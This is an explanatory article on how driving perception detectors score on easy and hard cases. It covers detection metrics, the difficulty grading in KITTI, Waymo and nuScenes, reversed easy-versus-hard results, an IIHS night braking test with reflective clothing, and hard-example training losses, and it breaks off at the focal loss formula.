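# How driving perception systems perform on easy and hard cases

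## What makes a driving scene easy or hard for a perception system?

A perception system is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the objects and road around the vehicle. The data come from cameras, radar and, on many automated vehicles, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras record edges, colour and light but give poor depth. Lidar locates objects accurately in three dimensions, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser. These figures come from *nuScenes*, the paper by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues that introduced a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. Neural networks interpret the data. The most studied of them is the detector, which outputs boxes around objects, each with a class (car, pedestrian,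 bicycle) and a confidence score.

One would expect a detector to do well on a car 15 metres ahead in daylight and badly on a half-hidden pedestrian at night, so developers concentrate on hard scenes. Caesar and colleagues, for example, picked their 1,000 scenes by hand, looking for construction sites, jaywalkers, rare vehicles and other situations that might trouble an automated car. Training and testing that concentrate on hard scenes might leave a perception system weaker than it should be in simple ones, or even worse on easy cases than on hard ones. Whether this happens depends on how one measures performance and on what "easy" means, and researchers use that word in at least four ways.

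### From one camera frame to a score

Suppose a forward camera records a street with five cars. Cars A, B and C are nearby and fully visible. Cars D and E are far down the road, each about 30 pixels tall. A human labeller has drawn a tight box around each car. The detector receives only the image and returns six boxes, each with the class "car" and a score between 0 and 1.

The developer chooses a confidence threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. The evaluation then pairs the surviving boxes with the labels. The usual test for a pair is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

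IoU = area(prediction ∩ label) / area(prediction ∪ label)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe released in 2012, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*). Waymo's *3D Detection*, the rules for a challenge on the robotaxi company's open dataset, sets the same values for 3D boxes.

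Suppose a near car is 100 pixels wide and 60 tall, and the predicted box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The predicted and true boxes share 5,400 of the 6,600 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.82, and the car counts as found. The same 10-pixel error on a distant car 40 pixels wide and 25 tall leaves 750 shared pixels out of 1,250, an IoU of 0.60, and the car counts as missed. Some of the gap in measured performance between near and distant objects therefore comes from the matching rule.

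A box that matches a label is a true positive, a box that matches no label is a false positive, and a label that no box matches is a miss. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that match real objects. The table lists the six boxes in order of score, with a running count.

| Score | What the box covers | Correct reports so far | Precision | Recall |
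|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | near car A | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | near car B | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | a reflection in a shop window | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | distant car D | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | distant car E | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | near car C | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the detector has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the reflection but also loses cars D and E. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by summarising precision over all levels of recall. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper behind the Waymo dataset, define it as

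AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The maximum means that each level of recall gets the best precision available at that level or any higher one. In the example, the first 40% of recall has a precision of 1 and the remaining 60% has a precision of 5/6, so AP is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, or 90%. The mean of AP over classes is mAP.

When the cars in the same frame are grouped by distance, recall at the 0.5 threshold is worse for the easy, near cars, because the detector finds two of the three near cars and both distant ones. AP is better for the near cars, at 92% against 67%, if the reflection, which has no true distance, counts as a false positive in both groups and each group ignores boxes that match cars in the other. This is because the detector gives the reflection a higher confidence score than both distant cars, D and E, but only one of the near cars.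 Six boxes in one frame are too few to show how real detectors perform, but the example shows that a claim about easy and hard cases needs to specify the metric and, for recall, the threshold.

The nuScenes benchmark instead matches detections to labels by the distance between box centres on the ground, and averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Pedestrians take up so little ground that a detection placed slightly to one side may not overlap the label at all. When Caesar and colleagues applied KITTI's overlap rule to the same detectors, AP for pedestrians and bicycles fell to zero. The choice of rule also changed how a camera detector ranked against two lidar detectors on bicycles.

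Two detectors with nearly the same mean score can perform very differently on individual classes. PointPillars, a lidar detector, and MonoDIS, a camera detector, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 30.5% and 30.4%. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) reports that PointPillars scored 68.4% on cars, compared with 47.8% for MonoDIS, but only 1.1% on bicycles, compared with 24.5% for MonoDIS.

### The difficulty rules of three datasets

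KITTI grades each object's difficulty by the height of its box in pixels, by occlusion (how much other things hide it) and by truncation (how much of it lies outside the image). Waymo uses the number of lidar points that fall on the object and a difficulty mark from the labellers. The nuScenes dataset has no official easy and hard levels, but researchers can build them from each object's visibility attribute and its distance, which can be calculated from its position.

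| Dataset | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Easy | at least 40 pixels tall, fully visible, at most 15% truncated |
| KITTI | Moderate | at least 25 pixels tall, at most partly occluded, at most 30% truncated |
| KITTI | Hard | at least 25 pixels tall, occlusion up to "difficult to see", at most 50% truncated |
| Waymo | LEVEL_1 | more than 5 lidar points and no LEVEL_2 mark |
| Waymo | LEVEL_2 | 1 to 5 lidar points, or a LEVEL_2 mark; scores also include LEVEL_1 objects |
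| nuScenes | no named levels | distance and visibility recorded for each object; scoring stops at 50 metres |

The KITTI limits are minimums and maximums, so every easy object also satisfies the rule for moderate, and every moderate object satisfies the rule for hard. Waymo's LEVEL_2 score also includes the easier objects. This overlap makes differences between levels look smaller than they are. Suppose a test set holds 100 easy cars and 100 more that only the moderate rule admits. If recall is 90% on the easy level and 92% on the moderate level, recall on the additional cars alone must be 94%, so the published figures show a gap of 2 points when the real gap is 4. Waymo also reports results by distance, in bands of 0 to 35 metres, 35 to 50 metres and beyond 50 metres. These bands do not overlap, so they allow a clearer comparison.

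An error in KITTI's scoring script shows that a rule alone can lower the easy score. Until April 2017, according to cvlibs, the script applied the minimum height to labels but not to detections. At the easy level, a correct box around a car 30 pixels tall therefore had no label to match and counted as a false positive. In the example frame, this error would make the correct boxes around D and E false positives and cut the AP of the near cars from 92% to 83%. The maintainers fixed the script, but the date still matters when comparing old KITTI figures across levels. Even on the current leaderboard, a few entries score slightly higher on moderate than on easy.

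Waymo's rule has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't account for lighting. Lidar supplies its own light, so the number of points on a car is a poor guide to whether a camera could see it. Unless a labeller intervenes, a car with six points is LEVEL_1 whether the street is sunlit or unlit. Sun and colleagues say only that the criteria can depend on both the labellers and the object's statistics, so the labellers' role in the grading remains rather unclear.

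All three datasets also exclude some of their hardest objects before scoring begins. Waymo leaves out boxes that contain no lidar points. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the dataset's creation, reports that the team discarded boxes with neither lidar nor radar points because these were probably hidden or distant objects. *Far3Det* (2022), a study of long-range detection, criticises the 50-metre limit in nuScenes and finds that almost half of the objects beyond that distance contain no lidar points. KITTI keeps some nearly invisible objects, but ranks entrants on the moderate level and gives the hard results for reference only. The benchmarks' hard cases therefore include only objects that the sensors registered and the rules allowed. If anything, this makes detectors look better on hard cases than they are and understates the gap between hard and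 easy ones.

### Four meanings of difficulty

The dataset rules mostly describe viewing conditions, and the terms "easy case" and "hard case" are used here in that sense. An easy case is an object or scene with favourable viewing conditions (near, unobstructed, well lit, uncluttered), and a hard case is one with unfavourable conditions (distant, hidden, dark, crowded), regardless of how the model performs on it. Conditions that are bad for one sensor may be harmless for another. In the *nuScenes* supplement, the lidar detector's mAP was 36% lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set, while the two camera detectors' scores were 55% and 58% lower. Fong and colleagues concede that some labels rest on lidar or radar for objects that no camera could see, which unfairly penalises camera-only detectors.

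Labels for viewing conditions can also be poor. The annotators labelled a scene as rainy if there were drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was falling, so MonoDIS doing 3% better on the rain scenes than on the full set does not show that it performs better in rain.

In a second sense, an example is hard if a given model currently makes a large error on it. Such examples are called high-loss, after the loss function that measures how wrong each output is during training. When no label is available, the model's uncertainty is often used instead. Fong and colleagues report that about 75% of the 93,000 labelled images in nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, were chosen as challenging based on an image detector's uncertainty, with extra weight on rare classes, bad weather and night. The rest were drawn uniformly to keep the set representative. Hard example mining, the practice of choosing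 or emphasising high-loss examples in training, relies on the same sense of difficulty.

Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, grade whole scenes this way. They ran one detector, SparseBEV, on their images and computed its nuScenes detection score, which gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. They then divided the images into equal groups by score, with lower scores meaning higher difficulty. A small network learned to predict the group from the image, and when its uncertainty passed a limit, the scene was assigned the highest difficulty. The purpose was to save energy in simple traffic by running models that need less computation. Grading by a detector's score is sensible for that purpose, and Xia and colleagues argue that general ratings of image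 quality poorly predict how well a detector will do.

Researchers can also judge difficulty by pooling results from many models. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017) presents the KITTI examples that were easiest and hardest for the methods submitted to the benchmark. A pooled ranking depends much less on any single detector, though detectors that share training data and design will probably fail on some of the same examples.

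Difficulty can be defined by how hard an image is for people to interpret. For *MUSES* (Brödermann, 2024), annotators labelled each image twice. In the second stage they had extra material, such as footage of the same place in normal conditions, which let them fill in regions that had been uncertain, for example behind a droplet on the lens. A pixel counts as not difficult if its label stayed fully consistent across the two stages. It has instance difficulty if its class stayed the same but the annotators could not settle which object it belonged to, and class difficulty otherwise. The work took 11,827 hours, or 4.6 hours per image, so few datasets are likely to copy this method. KITTI has a cruder human measure, based on the boxes people failed to recognise. These made up about 2% of its hard set, which caps recall there at about 98%.

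The last sense is rarity. A rare case seldom occurs in the data, and it may be easy or hard to see. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common, compared with 36 times in KITTI. Rare classes are often hard to see as well, which makes it difficult to tell which of the two caused a failure. PointPillars reached an AP of only about 1% on bicycles, one of the rarer classes, but 30% when the evaluation kept only boxes on roads and sidewalks. The *nuScenes* supplement suggests that this is because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and largely hidden. The training data was the same in both evaluations, so much of the failure came from the viewing conditions and not from a shortage of examples.

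| | Common in the data | Rare in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | A car 15 metres ahead in the same lane at noon | An ambulance standing in the open 15 metres ahead at noon |
| Hard to see | A parked car mostly hidden behind another parked car | A person in a wheelchair crossing an unlit road from behind a van |

A detector that misses a clearly visible ambulance has failed on an easy case, but perhaps only because its training data included few ambulances. If we compare that failure with a success on half-hidden family cars, the difference could come from how familiar the objects are, so we would learn little about how visibility affects detection.

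### What an inverted profile is, and what could produce one

A perception system has an inverted profile when its measured performance is lower on easy cases than on comparable hard cases. To be comparable, the cases must at least involve the same detector, object class and metric, and have a similar number of training examples.

The definition only works if difficulty does not depend on the model under test. If an example x counts as hard whenever the model's loss ℓ(x) exceeds some limit t, every hard example has a larger loss than every easy one. The average loss is then also larger over the hard group, for any model and any t, so an inverted profile is impossible. Xia and colleagues grade scenes by SparseBEV's own scores, so SparseBEV necessarily scores lowest on the scenes graded difficult. A different detector could in principle have an inverted profile under the same grading.

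Retraining the model and testing it again does not remove the problem. Some examples have a high loss partly by chance, and a second training run will tend to do better on them even if the model has not been improved. It is cleaner to define the easy and hard groups before running the detector, using box height, occlusion, distance and lighting, or human judgement.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that concentrating on hard cases in training and testing gives perception systems an inverted profile, in which they do worse on easy cases than on hard ones. No known study shows this across a whole system. The evidence comes from particular detectors on particular slices (subsets of test data defined by a shared property, such as pedestrians within 20 metres at night). Two weaker forms are more plausible. One is that easy cases get too little training. A detector might then find 97% of near,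 unobstructed pedestrians when a different mix of training examples would have given 99%. It might still find only 70% of distant pedestrians, so its profile would look normal. To see the loss, you would need to compare it with a second detector that differs from it only in training emphasis.

The other weaker form concerns testing. If a benchmark contains few simple scenes, or includes them in an average dominated by hard ones, a detector's faults on easy cases can go unnoticed. The detector's training may have been well balanced, but the published score can't be used to determine whether it performs well or badly on easy cases.

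## Do detectors ever do worse on cases that look easy?

Detectors usually score highest on easy cases and get worse as viewing conditions deteriorate. Results in monocular 3D detection show this clearly. The detector has to estimate each car's real-world position, size and heading from a single camera image, which gives the direction to the car but not its distance. KITTI applies its 70% overlap rule to the 3D boxes, so even the best detectors score low.

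Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, compare their detector with 15 earlier ones on KITTI's official test set. For every detector, AP on cars falls from easy to moderate and from moderate to hard. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, report the same pattern for their detector, MonoPCA. The table shows some of these results.

| Detector | Easy AP (%) | Moderate AP (%) | Hard AP (%) |
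|---|---|---|---|
| MonoFlex (2021) | 19.94 | 13.89 | 12.07 |
| MonoDETR (2023) | 25.00 | 16.47 | 13.58 |
| MonoCoP (2026) | 27.54 | 19.11 | 16.33 |
| MonoPCA (2026) | 30.34 | 20.55 | 17.84 |
| MonoMIP (2026) | 30.85 | 21.66 | 18.77 |

The gaps between difficulty levels are too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs. Ulurak and Kıraç trained MonoMIP ten times with the same settings and tested each version on KITTI's validation set, labelled images held back from training. Moderate AP ranged from 24.80% to 25.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. In the best run, easy AP was 7.4 points higher than moderate AP.

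Because KITTI's levels overlap, the drop is steeper than the table shows. Ulurak and Kıraç also scored separate groups of cars. AP was 18.23% for fully visible cars, 7.40% for partly hidden ones and 1.49% for largely hidden ones. AP fell even more with truncation, from 20.84% for cars with little or no truncation to 2.58% at the medium level and 1.18% at the highest.

Detectors also do better on easier cases in other datasets. On Waymo's less difficult objects (LEVEL_1), with the required overlap lowered to 0.5, MonoMIP's AP was 24.59% within 30 metres, 9.18% between 30 and 50 metres, and 2.25% beyond that. Zhang and colleagues converted nuScenes labels to KITTI's format and found an AP of 13.75% on easy cars and 12.03% on moderate ones.

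Lidar detectors also lose accuracy with distance. *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images* (2019) describes a road test in which a detector found a reference vehicle 97.0% of the time at close range, then 80.9% and 25.3% as the distance grew. In *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026), which covers systems that pool lidar data from several vehicles or roadside units, one detector's AP on vehicles dropped from 81.0% near the sensor to 36.5% far away. AP on pedestrians changed little with distance, because people are so small that few laser pulses hit them even at close range. A nearby pedestrian in the open is therefore still fairly hard for lidar to detect, even though the case may look easy to us.

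### Cars very close to the camera

Cars only a few metres away are one exception to the usual pattern. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, built a detector on CenterNet, an earlier design that represents each object by its centre point. They measured AP by distance on KITTI's validation images under the moderate rule. They used overlapping 10-metre bands, so the value plotted at 20 metres covers cars 15 to 25 metres away.

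Ma and colleagues found that average precision (AP) was lower for very close cars than for cars slightly farther away, even though it otherwise fell steeply with distance. Beyond a certain range, none of the models they tested made any correct detections. They plot these results without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Their appendix attributes the drop to a shortage of training examples, to truncation, and to a mismatch between two definitions of a car's centre. It gives the number of cars in two distance bands, counted over all of KITTI's labelled images:

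| Distance | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Ungraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 m | 2,131 | 1,428 | 963 | 1,457 | 5,979 |
| 10 to 20 m | 2,639 | 1,840 | 1,670 | 558 | 6,707 |

The evaluation ignores ungraded cars, which are usually too hidden or truncated even for the hard level. Without them, the nearer band has 4,522 cars and the farther one 6,149, so the nearer band has about 26% fewer usable examples. This shortage could lower AP somewhat, but Ma and colleagues report no experiment that equalises the number of examples in the two bands, so its effect is a guess.

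Truncation is common at close range because a car just ahead or to one side often extends beyond the edge of the image. According to *MoCA3D* (2026), when a detector predicts the corners of a 3D box directly in the image, the predicted corners of a truncated object may collapse towards the image border, making the estimated shape wrong.

Ma and colleagues give two examples of the problem: a red car 3.7 metres away that is 88% truncated and a black car 6.2 metres away that is 34% truncated. Neither car can explain the drop in their plot, because the moderate rule allows at most 30% truncation. The counts also give little support to their view that a large proportion of cases in the nearer band are hard. Among graded cars, 47% in the nearer band are easy and 21% are hard, compared with 43% and 27% in the farther band. The extra difficult cars at close range are ungraded, so they do not affect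 the score directly.

The mismatch between centres is a more promising explanation, since KITTI's grades do not measure it. CenterNet treats the centre of the 2D box as the point where the centre of the 3D car appears in the image. These points nearly coincide for a distant car, but perspective separates them for a close one by making its near end look much larger than its far end. Truncation can separate them further. When Ma and colleagues trained their detector to locate the projected 3D centre instead, moderate AP rose from 11.12% to 12.65%. These figures are averages over all distances, so they don't show whether the drop at close range disappeared.

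There is also reason to expect the mismatch to do less harm at close range. Ma and colleagues calculate that placing the centre 8 pixels off horizontally and 6 vertically shifts a car by 0.85 metres at a distance of 60 metres, but by only 0.07 metres at 5 metres. The 0.7 overlap rule allows an error of at most about 0.62 metres for a car of average size, so the mismatch would have to be many times larger for a close car before it alone caused a miss.

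The drop does not appear in every detector. *RefinedMPL* (2019) presents a method that estimates the depth of each pixel, turns these depths into an artificial lidar scan and runs a lidar detector on it. Its accuracy was 27.73% over all distances, 53.30% within 20 metres and higher still within 10 metres.

Other studies do find that performance peaks at a short distance and declines closer in, but with causes that make the closest cases harder to see:

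- *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) covers unusual objects on the road, of kinds absent from the training data. Methods mostly performed best at 4 to 12 metres. At closer range, part of the object was often hidden.
- In *PaniCar* (2025), an object detector called Faster R-CNN looked at a vehicle with its emergency lights on. The detector's average confidence was highest at 10 metres and lower at 3 to 10 metres, where the lights overwhelmed the camera. Confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, and the experiment used very few distances.

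These findings do not show that a detector does worse when a car is near, complete and in plain view. The closest case is in *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images*. In city test drives, the detector did not reliably find nearby objects at the side of the vehicle, although lidar sees in all directions and such objects return plenty of points. No miss rate was measured. The suspected cause is a gap in the labels rather than an emphasis on hard cases, because KITTI has labels only for the area in front of the car that its camera can see. The same detector did recognise objects beside and behind the vehicle at more typical distances.

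### Near-range errors hidden by a normal profile

Under the weaker hypothesis about training, a detector can do best on near cars and still find fewer of them than a rival does. Ulurak and Kıraç's results on Waymo contain an example, again with LEVEL_1 objects and a required overlap of 0.5:

| Detector | All distances | 0 to 30 m | 30 to 50 m | Beyond 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCoP | 11.76% | 27.59% | 6.03% | 1.48% |
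| MonoMIP | 12.05% | 24.59% | 9.18% | 2.25% |

MonoMIP has the better overall AP of the two detectors, but it is 3 points worse than the other on the nearest vehicles.

The cause may be MonoMIP's geometry. It samples image features on four imaginary horizontal planes at fixed heights, and the Waymo test kept the heights chosen for KITTI's camera. On KITTI, MonoMIP beats MonoCoP at all three difficulty levels. In one Waymo scene, a version with shifted planes detected a nearby vehicle that the standard version missed. Ulurak and Kıraç caution that they trained the two versions separately, so the planes may not explain the difference. Nothing suggests that MonoMIP's training favoured hard examples, making it better at detecting distant cars but worse at detecting near ones.

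Zhang and colleagues found an error that many monocular detectors share and that matters most at close range. These detectors estimate distance from the apparent height of a car:

z = f × H / h

Here z is the distance, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is the height of its 2D box. The formula is exact for a flat object. But a car has depth, and the bottom edge of its 2D box comes from the nearest part of the car, so the formula gives the distance to the nearest corner rather than the centre. Zhang and colleagues correct this by adding half the 3D box's extent along the camera's viewing direction, which they calculate from the predicted size and heading.

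An average KITTI car is 3.53 metres long, so when it is seen from directly behind, the missing half-length is about 1.8 metres. A box of the right size displaced by that much has an IoU of 0.33 with the true box, so it would count as a miss however clearly the car appeared in the image. Actual errors are usually smaller because detectors such as MonoMIP add a learned correction to the formula.

The missing length is the same at every distance, while other depth errors grow with distance. Correcting it should therefore improve detection of near cars most, and the Waymo results are consistent with this. MonoPCA's AP was 4.77 points higher than MonoCoP's within 30 metres and 1.61 points higher between 30 and 50 metres. Some of this gain comes from training MonoPCA with a larger teacher network to improve its size and heading estimates. On KITTI's validation images, the distance correction alone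 raised moderate AP from 23.98% to 25.07%.

More easy examples may help too. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents MonoIA, a detector trained to cope with different camera properties, such as focal length. Its largest gain on KITTI was at the easy level. The paper links this to training with varied camera properties, which increases the number of easy objects. If that is right, the original training data had too few easy cars. But the method also changed other things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding easy cars.

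### Reversed columns in published tables

Occasionally a detector's published scores are higher on hard cases than on easy ones. The table compares several such results with related ones. "Bird's-eye" means the evaluation compares only the boxes' outlines on the ground.

| Detector and test | Easy AP (%) | Moderate AP (%) | Hard AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet, 3D, overlap 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
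| CenterNet, bird's-eye, overlap 0.7 | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.21 |
| CenterNet, 3D, overlap 0.5 | 20.00 | 17.50 | 15.57 |
| Ma and colleagues' version, no centre correction, 3D, overlap 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Ma and colleagues' version, with centre correction, 3D, overlap 0.7 | 13.98 | 10.81 | 9.59 |
| *RefinedMPL*, cars within 10 m, 3D, overlap 0.7 | 52.66 | 61.17 | 61.72 |
| *RefinedMPL*, cars within 10 m, bird's-eye, overlap 0.7 | 73.36 | 79.33 | 80.60 |

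The CenterNet result is weak evidence of a reversal. All three scores are below 1%, so almost none of its boxes were accurate enough to count, and a few chance matches could change the order. When the required overlap drops to 0.5, the same detector shows the usual pattern. Ma and colleagues also trained their own version of this design without a centre correction. Its easy score was the highest of the three, though its hard score was 0.12 points above its moderate one.

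That version also shows that a reversal can depend on the task. It detected cars well in the 2D image, with scores that fell in the normal order from easy to hard (98.08%, 92.31% and 84.75%), but it failed to place them correctly in 3D space. After Ma and colleagues added the centre correction, the 3D scores rose about tenfold and were also highest on easy cases and lowest on hard ones.

*Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues* (2026) reprints the CenterNet figures in a comparison with other detectors, so it adds no new evidence about CenterNet. The system tested in the paper has the usual order, with 3D scores of 11.88%, 10.50% and 9.98%.

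*RefinedMPL* reports a reversal that is harder to dismiss. Its 3D score for cars within 10 metres is 8.5 points lower at the easy level than at the moderate level, and the detector is clearly working. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap because, judging by Ma and colleagues' counts, KITTI's validation images probably contain hundreds of easy cars at this range.

The scoring method could still make a detector score lower on easy cases. Suppose there are 50 easy cars within 10 metres and 50 more cars that count only at the moderate level. The detector finds 40 in each group and also reports 20 cars that don't exist. At the easy level, 40 of the 60 counted reports are correct, a precision of 67%. At the moderate level, 80 of 100 are correct, a precision of 80%. Recall is 80% at both levels, so the detector is no better at finding the harder cars. Precision is lower at the easy level because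 the same 20 false reports are counted alongside fewer correct ones.

This effect should be especially strong at close range. KITTI ignores reported boxes that are shorter than the level's minimum height, so the easy level normally drops many small false boxes that the moderate level counts. False boxes within 10 metres are much taller than both minimums, so both levels count them. We would need separate recall figures for each group of cars to tell whether *RefinedMPL*'s detector really did worse on the easier ones.

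### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

A test of complete vehicles showed a more striking reversal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, examined automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop a car when a pedestrian is in its path. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at a right angle.

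The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black trousers with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips along the limbs and joints, or white. The researchers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. They tested every combination with low-beam headlights, and also tested the dummy in black with high beams and no other light.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped:

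| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
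| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all, at any lighting level, for the dummy with reflective strips, which are meant to make a person easier to see. On a moving body, the strips reveal the pattern of a human walk, which drivers recognise quickly. The strips made the most difference for the Mazda at 20 lux. It cut its speed by 84% on average when the dummy wore plain black, but did not slow when strips were added. The distance, speed, lighting and dummy were the same, so this comparison is much cleaner than one between near and distant cars in a dataset.

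The results for other clothing are less consistent. Without crosswalk lighting, the Mazda slowed more for white clothing and the reflective jacket than for black, as expected, but at 20 lux it slowed more for black. The Honda did better with white than with black whenever the crosswalk was lit, but it slowed less for white at 20 lux than at 10 lux, and it never slowed for the reflective jacket. High beams did help. With them on and the dummy in black, the Honda shed 40% of its speed, the Mazda 68% and the Subaru 100%. These results suggest that two of the three systems were sensitive to a pedestrian's appearance in ways that don't match how visible the pedestrian is to people.

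IIHS says it is unclear why the Honda and Mazda performed poorly with the strips. Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or that the detection algorithms may be unable to handle changes in how pedestrians look at night.

The reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, so they may have been bright enough to overwhelm parts of the camera image, much as emergency lights did in *PaniCar*. That would have made the dummy harder to make out in the image, even though such strips make a person easier for a driver to see. Another possibility is that training data seldom includes pedestrians in black with bright strips along their limbs. IIHS notes that real roadway workers' gear is usually orange or yellow.

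The standard IIHS test would not have revealed the problem, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Under the night-time ratings in use before 2024, the Forester had the top grade of "superior", the CR-V had "advanced", and IIHS had not rated the CX-5.

We also can't tell from a braking test whether a learned detector was at fault. The software has to detect the pedestrian, track their movement, predict whether they will enter the car's path and decide whether the evidence justifies braking. A car that doesn't slow may have missed the dummy or detected it with too little confidence to act. To tell which happened, we would need a recording of the detector's output during each run.

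The sensors may also differ between cars. An earlier IIHS study, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, tested eight small SUVs whose braking systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. The Forester's near-perfect result shows that a production car can handle reflective strips, but its advantage could come from better sensors, better training or a lower threshold for braking.

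## Does a training loss that favours hard examples harm easy ones?

Training adjusts a detector's parameters to lower its loss. Many training methods give extra weight to high-loss examples, which reduces the influence of examples the detector already gets right. If focusing on hard cases makes detectors worse at easy ones, these methods are an obvious possible cause.

In this setting, an example is usually a candidate region rather than a scene or an object. The detector has to classify each of these image patches as an object or as background. Most easy examples are background, so reducing their weight mainly affects empty road and sky and has much less effect on nearby cars.

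### Why detectors need reweighting

A one-stage detector classifies a dense grid of regions directly. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) puts the number at about 100,000 per image, only a few of which contain objects. A two-stage detector first narrows the image down to one or two thousand promising regions, but most of these are still background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) gives 70 background regions to each object as a typical ratio at this stage.

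The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer. For a background region, p is the probability of background.

Suppose a detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 in each of an image's 100,000 background regions and 0.1 in each of its 10 object regions. Each background region has a loss of only 0.01, but together they total about 1,005. The object regions have a loss of 2.3 each, or 23 in total. The detector is wrong only about the objects, yet they make up about 2% of the loss, so training would mostly make the detector slightly more certain about background.

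One remedy is to give every object region a larger fixed weight than every background region. Lin and colleagues tried this on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the best fixed weight raised AP from 30.2% to 31.1%. But a patch of sky and a signpost that looks like a person still get the same weight, since both are background.

### Online hard example mining

The idea of training on mistakes is much older than today's detectors. In the 1990s, researchers building face detectors would train a model, run it on more images, add its false alarms to the training data and train it again. This is too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of updates. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the selection inside each update, a method they called online hard example mining (OHEM). They applied it to Fast R-CNN, a two-stage detector:

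1. Take two training images, with about 2,000 candidate regions each.
2. Run the detector on every region and compute its loss, which combines the error in the class with the error in the box's position.
3. Sort the regions by loss. Where two overlap with an IoU above 0.7, drop the one with the lower loss, so that the same mistake does not count many times.
4. Keep the 64 regions with the highest loss in each image and update the parameters using only these.

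Easy regions do not affect that update. If the only object in an image is a car seen from a familiar angle, all 64 regions may be background.

Favouring hard examples did not make the detector worse at easy objects overall. On COCO, AP rose from 3.5% to 5.0% for small objects, from 18.8% to 23.7% for medium ones and from 34.6% to 37.9% for large ones, which are generally the easiest. The baseline figures came from a public leaderboard, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

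Shrivastava and colleagues also tested favouring hard examples on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set of photographs with 20 classes, where it raised mean AP from 67.2% in their own baseline to 69.9%. AP fell by 3.4 points for aeroplanes and 2.5 for sofas, but rose for all the road users, by 0.3 points for cars, 1.5 for bicycles, 1.7 for motorbikes, 3.1 for buses and 4.4 for people. With more training data, AP for aeroplanes improved too, and AP for sofas was only 0.6 points below the baseline.

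Every 20,000 updates, the OHEM paper also measured the average loss over all candidate regions in the training set, including those the method had skipped. OHEM produced the lowest average of the methods compared, including one that trained on 2,048 regions at a time without selecting hard ones. If the detector had been forgetting easy regions on a large scale, this average should have risen.

### Focal loss

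Focal loss keeps every region but reduces the weight of those that the detector already classifies well. Lin and colleagues define it as

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

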